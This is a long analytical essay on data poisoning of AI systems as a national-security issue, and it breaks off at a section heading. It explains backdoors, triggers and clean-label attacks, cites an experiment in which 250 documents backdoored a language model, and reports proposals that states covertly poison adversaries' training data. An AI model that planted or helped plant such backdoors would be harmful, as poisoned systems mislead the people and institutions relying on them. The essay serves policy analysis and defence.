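# Training data as a strategic vulnerability: data poisoning and the contest over data between states

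## How AI systems depend on data, and what it means to corrupt it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns, so that the finished system behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that learned to recognise computer worms. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that governments, armies and firms increasingly rely on data and models that they do not fully control.

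### Learning from examples

Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, whereas a machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, called training data. For example, an engineer building a program to tell trucks from tanks by length might give it the lengths of three trucks (6, 7 and 8 metres) and three tanks (9, 10 and 11 metres). The program calculates the mean length of each class, 7 metres for trucks and 10 for tanks, and sets its threshold at the midpoint, 8.5 metres. It then classes anything shorter as a truck and anything longer as a tank. The threshold comes from the data rather than from the engineer, so changing the data can change the threshold.

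A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works on the same principle but has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, where the vehicle program has one. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. What the model can later produce about a country, a drug or a piece of code depends on the regularities this process leaves in the parameters. An inspector cannot read those regularities directly from the parameters the way they could read the vehicle program's threshold of 8.5.

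Developers want so much text because performance improves with it. NIST cites an estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters would make the best use of its computing budget with about 11 trillion tokens. Current models are trained on far more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models it describes. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 190,000 years to read that much, assuming four tokens to every three words.

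So software checks the data. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated web pages. It says it does this to avoid "model collapse", a decline in quality that can occur when models train on machine-generated text. But a filter designed to remove low-quality text may well miss sabotage, because false claims can be well written.

Smaller systems have the same difficulty. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, consider a system that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles. It needs pictures of each type from many angles, in varying light and in infrared. Analysts do not have the capacity to check that every picture shows what it should.

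### Where outside material comes in

Most companies say little about their data, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model's training in unusual detail. For the team's largest model, pretraining, the long first stage on broad data, used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. A further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text followed. The team then trained copies of the model on tasks, with software scoring the results. The last stage was fine-tuning, which fits a model to a task or a standard of behaviour. It used about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, roughly 2% of all the text.

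The web is the main source of pretraining data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined the public dataset Dolma 3. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, accounts for 97% of its documents and Wikipedia for 0.067%. Modern datasets also include text generated by AI models. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of such synthetic text for pretraining. Flaws in one model's output can therefore be passed on to the next model trained on it.

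Organisations typically collect example instructions and answers for fine-tuning through crowdsourcing or from open-source contributors, and have trouble vetting them, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Outside contractors also supply data, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that an adversary could infiltrate these contractors, though it adds that researchers have paid less attention to how practical this would be. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that an outsider can try to reach pretraining simply by publishing on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the developer's own process. However, fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so they contain far fewer honest records to offset a false one.

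Retrieval gives a model material after training. When a user asks about a company's quarterly profit, for example, the software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model draws on those documents to answer, but its parameters do not change.

Outsiders can rarely audit a model's training data. Many developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, but the K2 Team notes that they seldom release the data used to train it. A ministry that adopts such a model usually has to trust data it cannot inspect.

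### What counts as poisoning

NIST defines data poisoning narrowly, as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attack makes a standard learning procedure serve the attacker's objective. The procedure itself still works as designed. Suppose, for example, that someone slips one false record into the vehicle program's data, a "truck" 15 metres long.

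| | Clean data | With one false record |
|---|---|---|
| Truck lengths (metres) | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8, 15 |
| Mean truck length | 7 | 9 |
| Mean tank length | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Verdict on a 9-metre tank | Tank | Truck |

The program's arithmetic is correct, but it now classes a 9-metre tank as a truck. It still classes the other five genuine vehicles correctly, so a tester who tried only short trucks and long tanks would notice nothing wrong. A more careful tester might run the program on its own training data and find that it classes the 15-metre "truck" as a tank, which ought to raise suspicion.

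The trick depends on there being so few records. Among 3,000 genuine trucks with the same mean length, one false entry would move the threshold by little more than a millimetre. But it isn't safe to assume that a large dataset protects a language model in the same way. Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which surprisingly few documents were enough to corrupt a model, whatever the size of the dataset.

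Several related problems resemble poisoning but call for different remedies. In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves the training alone and deceives the finished model with an altered input. A tank crew can deceive the clean program this way by turning the gun to the rear, which reduces the tank's measured length from 9 metres to 8 and puts it below the unchanged threshold of 8.5. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell give the example of an army that repaints its tanks in woodland camouflage because it knows the enemy's system was trained on tanks in desert colours.

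Their example of poisoning, which is hypothetical, is subtler. An army that expects surveillance paints a red star on its armoured vehicles in peacetime. The other side photographs them, labels the pictures, and trains a system that learns to identify tanks by the star. When war comes, the army removes the stars or paints them on civilian vehicles. It never touches the dataset, and every label is correct. Researchers call an attack clean-label when the labels on the poisoned examples would satisfy a human checker. The scheme would take discipline, since each unmarked tank the other side photographed would weaken the system's association between stars and tanks.

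Altering the documents that a system retrieves is different from altering its training data. A false web page can mislead a chatbot that fetches it, but the harm stops once the page is gone, unless the page has also entered a training set, where its influence can last longer. The literature does not always distinguish the two. In the summary of the memorandum, Hershkovitz counts the manipulation of ready-made models and "upstream knowledge repositories" as data poisoning, although the chapter on definitions limits the term to training data. NIST puts direct tampering with a model's parameters in a separate category, model poisoning. A wider definition covers more incidents, which explains some of the disagreement over how common poisoning is.

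Stealing data does not corrupt a model, because the model's behaviour stays the same. An adversary may query a finished model to extract memorised text or to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell imagine a state that discovers in this way that a rival trained a system on classified pictures of its new weapon. The weapon would no longer be secret, which may matter a great deal.

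Data can also be wrong or out of date without anyone having tampered with it. The 15-metre truck could be a typing error, or a real articulated lorry that someone was right to record. The threshold moves to 9.5 whether the entry is malicious, mistaken or correct. Poisoning requires intent, so NIST leaves accidental flaws out of its taxonomy. An investigator who wants to establish intent has to look at provenance, the record of where the data came from and who has changed it, because the model's mistakes look the same either way.

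### What attackers want, and who they are

The crudest aim is to make a system generally worse. In 2008 researchers attacked a spam filter by training it on "spam" messages full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail as well. In the vehicle program, adding a second false 15-metre truck would raise the mean truck length to 10.2 metres, above the mean for tanks. This would reverse the rule, so the program would count all three real trucks as tanks and the 11-metre tank as a truck. NIST notes that developers can usually detect damage on this scale from their ordinary performance figures.

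An attacker may prefer to cause one chosen error, such as making the 9-metre tank pass as a truck, while everything else works normally. Or the attacker may want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. A program that uses only length cannot learn one. But suppose it also records markings, and the attacker adds long vehicles with a white stripe to the training data, labelled as trucks. The program may then recognise every tank except those with a stripe. Standard tests can miss a backdoor, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* warns, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. This concealment requires the attacker to act twice, first to corrupt the training data and again to present the trigger when the system is in use.

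Graf and colleagues instead sort the aims by victim. Some attackers want to damage the model, while others want to reach its users by making it repeat the attackers' claims or recommend what they favour.

Hershkovitz's list of possible attackers begins with states, which have the patience for slow and deniable work. Contractors, state-aligned companies and patriotic hackers can act as their proxies. Insiders already handle the data, so they don't need to break in, and they may act out of a grievance or because a foreign service has recruited them. The list also includes business rivals, criminals who want a fraud detector to overlook certain payments, suppliers who pass on a corrupted model (sometimes unwittingly), activists, and hobbyists with little money.

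Much of this describes who could poison training data. Hershkovitz illustrates the mixing of state and criminal actors with NotPetya, a Russian operation that spread destructive software, and with paid editing of Wikipedia on China's behalf. NotPetya involved no training data, and the Wikipedia editing may not have been aimed at AI models. The memorandum calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but it also describes attacks at the various training stages as "largely theoretical" for language models already in use.

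Activists are the most open about their intentions. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who hope to fill the internet with misleading material, and artists who treat their pictures with Nightshade, a tool that makes images harder for AI systems to learn from while barely changing how they look. According to the article, commercial chatbots are difficult to poison, but hospitals, banks and government agencies may be easier targets because their systems often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' AI systems.

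### Three views of the danger

Hershkovitz and the Lieber Institute's contributor see poisoning as a weapon that states must prepare for, because an adversary can plant the damage cheaply and long before a conflict. Others see it as a familiar security problem that competent organisations can manage. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, writes that military AI as a whole brings no new kinds of vulnerability, though it leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. A third view is that sabotage is a lesser concern than control over the ordinary supply of data, which can be used to shape AI systems openly. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, concludes that states now have a stronger incentive to use their hold on the media for this purpose.

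Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help answer. How much corrupted data does an attacker need, and can an outsider get it into a training set? Does the corruption survive later training, and can a defender find it? Would a fault planted in peacetime still work in a war, against a system the attacker could never test? Could the victim prove who was responsible? Has state propaganda already changed the output of AI models? Does control over data give a state an advantage that its rivals cannot soon copy?

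## The view that data poisoning is a weapon states must prepare for

Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning requires neither access to a protected computer, as most cyberattacks do, nor an audience, as propaganda does. The attacker leaves corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it, and the developers bring it into their own systems during ordinary work. An analyst who later relies on one of those systems never sees the original falsehood, so has no chance to doubt it.

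Those who regard poisoning as a weapon add that a fault planted cheaply in peacetime is hard to trace and can go unnoticed until it is needed. Some want governments only to protect their own systems, while others want governments to corrupt their rivals' systems as well.

### How a false record could affect a decision

Hershkovitz describes an AI system as a building with three storeys. The ground floor is the data, which staff collect, check and store. The middle floor is the training algorithm, which turns the data into a model. The top floor is the application, where people use the model's output to make decisions.

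Suppose a foreign agent adds mislabelled pictures to a public collection of satellite images. A ministry trains a model on the collection, and the model learns to overlook one type of missile launcher. An intelligence officer relying on the model then wrongly reports that a base is empty. The harm comes when senior officials, who have never seen the pictures, act on the report. Hershkovitz considers satellite systems especially exposed because analysts often have no independent way to check what they show.

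One error can also reach many organisations. Intelligence agencies adapt public models for classified work, infrastructure operators reuse open-source vision models, and government departments share language software. A foreign state could therefore influence a classified system without entering a classified network. The defender has to worry about every document in the dataset, because an attack may need only a few. Hershkovitz points to an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters.

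### Faults planted in peacetime

Hershkovitz emphasizes backdoors that stay dormant until a war. The trigger could be a pattern that the enemy paints on its vehicles, a kind of radio interference that occurs only in battle, or an instruction that officers give only on certain missions. Peacetime tests would not include the trigger, so the system would pass them. Meanwhile, other units might copy the model or build on it, which would spread the backdoor.

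Data poisoning would undermine deterrence. A government deters an attack by threatening to punish it, but it can't threaten anyone over a backdoor it has not found. Even when the system fails, the cause may not be obvious. If an electricity company's model underestimates demand in a heatwave, for example, the engineers may blame drift, which is a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change, and the attacker can then deny involvement.

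Samuel White, a legal scholar, makes a similar point about timing in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), calling poisoning "primarily a pre-conflict activity". White contrasts it with contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, which does damage quickly and has little effect on civilians. Poisoned data may do no harm for years and then cause trouble in a civilian system that reused it, such as a hospital's. White sees this as grounds for restraint.

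Hershkovitz advises governments to assume that some poisoning will occur. They should demand provenance records when a dataset is created, rather than wait until a system is ready for use. They should also run war games in which officials receive plausible but unreliable output, to see whether anyone notices and what they do next. Much of this would be worth doing even if sabotage were rare, since provenance records also help trace honest mistakes.

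The memorandum explains how state sabotage could happen, but its evidence that such sabotage has happened is weaker. Its four main cases are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to misbehave in 2016; Pravda, a Russian-linked network that spreads propaganda online; and two research studies, one on web datasets and the other on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None involves one state disabling another's military or intelligence system. Hershkovitz also cites an experiment in which a sticker made vision models mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, but that was an evasion attack, since the researchers altered only the sign, not the training data.

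### The case for poisoning an adversary's systems

In the Lieber Institute article of June 2025, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, recommends that the United States use data poisoning in peacetime to corrupt Chinese and Russian military AI. For instance, it could tamper with the pictures from which enemy drones learn to recognise vehicles, so that the drones misidentify American ones. Conti would run this as covert action, which the president must approve and report to Congress but which the government does not publicly acknowledge.

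Conti thinks the surest method is to use a person, such as an engineer on the adversary's own project or an agent in a laboratory, university or military contractor, but admits that this is also the most difficult and dangerous method. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that poisoning is cheap and needs no break-in, because placing an agent in a weapons laboratory is a kind of break-in. The cheap method that Hershkovitz describes relies on public data, so it may not be available against an army that trains its targeting system on pictures from its own drones.

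Conti argues that agents could get access, noting that more than 90% of the Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there. But people who stay in the United States are badly placed to corrupt data in Beijing, so the figure is better evidence that a foreign service might find recruits in American laboratories.

Conti expects poisoning to have a modest effect, making misidentification more likely but not certain, and to work best alongside camouflage and decoys. An enemy drone that would have recognised nine vehicles in ten might, for example, recognise eight. Conti also hopes that commanders who learn to distrust their AI will fall back on slower human judgement. However, an attacker must keep the fault secret to achieve surprise, but let the enemy suspect it to spread distrust. A single backdoor could therefore do both only in sequence, spreading distrust after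 the enemy had seen it work.

Conti lists several risks. China and Russia are developing ways to validate their datasets and detect anomalies. They could also retaliate, and the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might keep using a corrupted system and blame the United States when the system killed civilians. Conti concludes that the need to protect American troops justifies data poisoning operations if the government controls them carefully.

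Hershkovitz cites Conti's article to support claims about lost trust, misidentified military targets and dormant backdoors. But Conti reports no case of a poisoned military system, so the agreement between the two works adds little evidence.

### Poisoning as part of a wider contest

*From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) includes data poisoning in a general theory of military competition. Emily Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, and Robert Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago. They argue that armies should compete for "analytic superiority" instead of racing to own the most advanced model. A force has this superiority if it can gather data, build models and use them in the field while preventing its opponent from doing the same.

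They divide the work into strategy, computing infrastructure, model-building and operations, and point out that an adversary can attack any step. In their example, two opposing forces, Blue and Red, both use AI to write intelligence assessments. Blue builds a more powerful model that draws on a new kind of data. Red poisons Blue's data and hides exploits in Blue's computers for use when fighting begins, rather than trying to match Blue's model. A weaker developer could cancel a stronger one's lead this way. The danger is greater if, as Goldman and Grossman say, good data about warfare is scarce, because an army that discovers the damage may have little else to train on.

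Poisoning takes up only a few lines of their article, and their examples from current wars don't include it. In 2024 Ukraine used drones with software that locks on to a target in the camera image, so Russian jamming of the operator's signal no longer mattered. In 2025 Russia gained an advantage with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. Both armies were competing hard to defeat each other's technology, but with methods they could test in the field within days.

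Chinese officers have similar ideas. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes "counter-AI warfare," which the official military newspaper, *PLA Daily*, set out in May 2025. The concept calls for simultaneous attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. The attacks on data include covertly adding corrupted examples. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists backdoors among the available techniques.

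The same officers worry about their own systems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from Chinese military publications for the research organisation RAND in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, and found that the writers expect AI to bring weaknesses, including backdoors. Breaking Defense (2021) described a study of 350 unclassified Chinese military contracts, none of which focused on securing datasets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that journal articles may be a poor guide to what an army does. Still, both sides have thought about the weapon and consider themselves exposed to it.

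### The comparison with military deception

In their Modern War Institute article, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell compare data poisoning to Operation Quicksilver. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army under General George Patton to make German commanders expect an invasion elsewhere. In the article's comparison, the invented army was the poisoned data, German analysis was the model, and the decision about where to concentrate the defences was the output.

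Data poisoning resembles the Allied deception of Germany in one important respect. German intelligence collected the false evidence itself and reasoned from it as usual, so the Allies did not have to break into German headquarters. A developer who gathers corrupted pictures makes the same mistake.

But Quicksilver fed false reports to analysts who were already trained, which makes it more like an evasion attack. A closer parallel to poisoning would be an army that holds the same harmless exercise near the border every autumn until its neighbour's analysts stop paying attention, and then invades under cover of the next one. The scheme to paint red stars on tanks in peacetime and remove them in war works the same way.

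The Allies were also reading German coded messages, so they could see whether the Germans believed in Patton's army and adjust the story if they did not. But someone who poisons a secret military model will rarely see its answers. Quicksilver also had to work for only a few months, whereas a backdoor planted in peacetime may have to last for years, even as the victim retrains the system.

Chinese exercises show that an army can deceive AI without interfering with its training. At Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units, according to Defense One. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real artillery. When its guns opened fire, they revealed their positions, and the exercise controllers judged that more than half its fire units had been destroyed. A commander who can do this with decoys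 in battle has less need for a backdoor planted years earlier.

### Defence, attack and what each requires

Many who take the threat seriously, including Hershkovitz and Starck and colleagues, ask only for defensive measures. Starck and colleagues want stricter rules for handling data and trained people involved at every stage of a system's life. Breaking Defense (2026) calls for provenance standards for any model used in defence or intelligence, arguing that nobody should rely on a model for accurate work unless they can verify what it was trained on.

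Like Conti, Chuck de Caro recommends attack. In C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), de Caro proposes flooding the web with misleading material for Chinese language models to absorb, and likens this to chaff, the strips of aluminium foil that Allied aircraft dropped to blind German radar. De Caro also suggests giving secret weapons names that already bring up masses of unrelated results, such as "Stormy Daniels" for a new fighter aircraft. But American developers collect much of the same web text, so their models would absorb the misleading material too.

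In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, 張 urges Taiwan's navy to pollute the data behind China's AI-assisted war games. 張 fears that Chinese systems could otherwise see through the concealment that Taiwanese forces depend on.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, conclude in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that the United States could sabotage the data behind China's AI research in some ways without breaking international law, though they say they are not advocating it. As a precedent, they cite doctored software that the United States let the Soviet Union obtain in the early 1980s, which they say led to a major pipeline disaster.

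Those who recommend attack need stronger evidence than those who recommend defence, because an attack works only if several conditions are met. The corrupted data must reach a dataset that the intended target uses, and enough of it must survive filtering and later training to change the model. The victim must fail to detect the change in testing. The trigger must then appear in a real war, and officers must act on the faulty output without checking it against other evidence.

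As an illustration, if each of these five steps had a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole operation would have a 17% chance (0.7 multiplied by itself five times). That is too low for a commander to base a battle plan on. But if a rival attacked ten systems separately, with the same odds each time, the chance of at least one success would be about 84%. A government could reasonably pay for defences against poisoning and still decide that poisoning was too unreliable to use itself.

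The attacker also has to remain hidden, since retaliation could outweigh the advantage of an operation that needs few resources. The case for special defences assumes that ordinary precautions, such as vetting suppliers and testing models before use, would not be enough.

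## The view that poisoning is a familiar and manageable security problem

Sceptics think ordinary precautions against poisoning are enough in most cases. They accept that researchers can corrupt a model in a laboratory, but they see poisoning as one more way to interfere with a computer system. Someone who wants to disrupt an organisation can usually do it more easily by stealing a password. Developers already filter their data and test their models, and investigators have confirmed few cases in which poisoning did any harm.

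### Familiar weaknesses with larger consequences

In a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova applies this view to NATO's armed forces, drawing on interviews and a closed workshop with experts. An adversary could attack military AI through its data, algorithms or computing power, but Kunertova considers all of these weaknesses familiar from cybersecurity. For example, someone who wants to alter a military dataset may first have to break into the computer that stores it, which the usual access controls can prevent.

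The experts thought people were the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, followed by data and algorithms. An officer may open a fraudulent email, trust a machine's answer too readily, or lose a skill that software has taken over. The experts named four hostile actions as most likely: blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They did not include poisoning training data, although a spy in a supplier's laboratory could learn which data to corrupt. These are expert judgements about the future rather than counts of past attacks.

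Kunertova does not conclude that the danger is small, because the consequences grow as armed forces rely more on AI. Suppose a poisoned model leaves enemy bridging equipment out of its summaries of reconnaissance reports. The omission may cause only a disagreement if an analyst also reads the reports, but if nobody else reads them, the commander may leave a river undefended.

The report recommends checking the data that enters decision-support systems, which combine many sources to advise commanders. It also advises armed forces to separate training from operational use, so that they can isolate poisoned data, and to limit how many people can alter a model's parameters. It recommends that they practise with industry how to respond to poisoning, and keep backup methods in working order. In the scenario Kunertova considers most plausible, "disciplined cyber hygiene" and a resilient power supply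 keep the risks manageable.

Poisoning resembles ordinary cyber risks more in how an attacker gets in than in how a defender repairs the damage. An engineer can often fix a software bug by rewriting a few lines, but a backdoor in a language model isn't located in particular lines of code, so the developer may have to find the corrupted data and train the model again. *On Generative AI Security* (Schneier, 2025) lists the lessons Microsoft's security testers drew from attacking 100 AI products, including that language models amplify existing risks and introduce new ones.

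### Security around the model

A model does not have to resist every attack if the system around it can catch its mistakes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that organisations can often manage the risk by designing their systems and procedures well. For example, a navy might use AI to find warships in satellite pictures but require a radar reading before firing. A poisoned image model could then mistake a fishing boat for a warship without causing the navy to attack the boat.

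The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. It adds that the Air Force can't test for every weakness. Ordinary cyber defence does little about false documents that developers themselves collect from the web.

### Why attackers prefer simple methods

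*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that attackers have easier options. A gradient shows how a model's answer would change with each small change to its input, and researchers often use gradients to calculate the smallest change that will fool the model. The paper argues that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given the researchers' attacks low priority.

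When they presented the paper in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and the pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks that have been known for decades.

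This evidence is incomplete because the company supplied only pages that the software had classified with low confidence. The researchers would never have seen a fake page that the software confidently classified as genuine.

A 2021 contest gave similar results. Competitors had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, without seeing how it worked. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to attackers choosing the cheapest method that works. Yet they found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave any cost in dollars.

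Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about war in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND study of attempts to hide a valuable military object from AI that analyses pictures, radar and radio signals. They found that cheaper, more practical methods often worked better than fooling the AI. An enemy who had broken into the network to alter the data could also do more destructive things there.

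Later papers repeat the argument more often than they test it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents involving AI agents, says attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks, provided the attacker has access to the network. Both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the point, so they are not independent confirmation. Microsoft's testers offer separate support, as they also concluded that breaking an AI system does not require gradients. But testers choose methods to suit their assignments, and real attackers may choose differently.

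The argument is harder to apply to poisoning, because most of this evidence concerns evasion attacks on finished models. Poisoning can also be simple. The 250 documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* combined ordinary text with a trigger and random tokens, and making them required no gradients. Simple methods can themselves be used to poison data, since an intruder could use a stolen password to alter a dataset.

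Whether attackers prefer cheap methods also depends on what they want. A criminal who steals passwords knows within hours whether a trick has worked, and can try another if it hasn't. An intelligence service that wants a fault to stay hidden until a war may accept more expense and a longer wait. Evidence about criminals is therefore a weak guide to what such a service would do.

### What the attacker does not know

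A saboteur usually has to act long before seeing any result. An agent who plants mislabelled pictures of missile launchers in a public collection, for instance, cannot know whether a rival's defence ministry will use that collection, discard the pictures as duplicates, or replace any model trained on them before a war begins. Kunertova similarly argues that cyber operations need prior intelligence to find the right datasets and processing centres.

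Replacing the model often would help the defender. For example, if each annual replacement had an even chance of dropping the corrupted pictures, they would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving three. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) similarly argues that intrusion-detection software is especially hard to fool when its model keeps changing. However, a new model will learn the old fault if its developers reuse the corrupted data.

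The defender also has the advantage of moving second. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* points out that the developer can inspect both the dataset and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the corrupted documents. The paper's experiments did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

Researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 4.7% said outsiders could reach both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, which is the access an attacker needs to plant a backdoor and later trigger it. Yet most of the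 poisoning papers the study covered assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) finds the same problem in studies of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Researchers often assume that a large share of the devices are malicious and that the same ones take part every time. In practice the system may choose devices at random, so an attacker can't count on being included.

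But about four in ten of those who told Grosse and colleagues that outsiders could not reach their training data still took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could alter it. An attacker also does not necessarily need to control 10% of a language model's data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, 250 documents were enough to poison the largest model, though they made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

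The RAND study also found that an attacker can fool a model without knowing much about it. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple model that classified 73% of small pictures correctly, then altered the pictures to fool it. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to develop the attack on a substitute model, still reduced it to 18%. These were evasion attacks, so the figures do not carry over to poisoning, but they suggest that secrecy alone is a poor defence.

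The choice of target adds another uncertainty. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that published success rates are averages over randomly chosen targets, and that some targets are much harder to poison than others. An army that needs the enemy to overlook a particular launcher can't switch to an easier target, as a vandal could.

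### What the lack of known cases shows

Public records contain few attacks on AI, and fewer that involve poisoning. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 26 documented attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024 in ATLAS, a database of attacks on machine learning. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it covers all kinds of alleged harm from AI.

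Surveys can reach cases that never made the news. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Two described poisoning, one of them in little detail. The other said that employees who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. This was insider sabotage, and it needed no technical skill.

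A third participant described a case in which one family of malicious software had become so common in the training data that it distorted a model. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Mistakes of this kind could inflate a count of attacks.

Those who worry about poisoning reply that few victims would notice it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, which named poisoning more often than any other attack as the greatest threat to their business. Of the 25 that answered a question about defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Their security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. The interviews are old, but newer attacks are also hard to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes one that survived 11 defences applied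 to the data.

Even a victim who noticed might not tell anyone. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop that discussed what prevents organisations from sharing accurate information about weaknesses in AI. Incident databases may also miss poisoning. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) assembled 7,714 incidents, mostly from databases of software flaws, with fewer from a database of harms and controversies. A dormant backdoor in a ministry's private model probably wouldn't appear in either type of database.

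If ten serious poisoning attacks had taken place, and each independently had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would remain unknown would be about 0.1%. If each had only a 5% chance, it would be about 60%. The absence of known attacks would therefore be strong evidence against ten attacks in the first case, but weak evidence in the second.

Nobody knows the true rate. But the reply doesn't show that secret attacks are common, since the record would also be empty if there had been none. Apruzzese and colleagues are similarly cautious about their claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

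### What the sceptical view depends on

Poisoning is manageable only if ordinary security covers material from outside. Nearly half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned models that someone else had made. A ministry that fine-tunes such a model can guard its own data perfectly and still import a backdoor, so it also needs provenance records from its suppliers.

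The view also depends on simple attacks remaining the better choice for the states that matter. An enemy might find poisoning public data more attractive if armed forces became much better at stopping phishing and intrusions, or if it wanted a hidden fault that no ordinary cyberattack could provide.

Finally, organisations have to adopt the precautions and maintain ways of working without their models. An army whose staff still practise planning supplies by hand can switch off a suspect model and plan more slowly. An army that no longer has such staff may have to keep using the model while engineers look for the fault.

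## The view that what matters most is who supplies the data

Hershkovitz and Kunertova disagree about how much harm a saboteur could do, but both are concerned with someone tampering with otherwise sound data. Other researchers and officials worry more about where the data comes from. A government that controls its country's newspapers also controls much of what a language model can learn about that country in the local language. A country full of factory sensors has records that its rivals can't find on the web. Neither needs to break into a computer or hide a backdoor, so these researchers and officials see secret sabotage as a small part of the problem.

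### Governments that fill the public record

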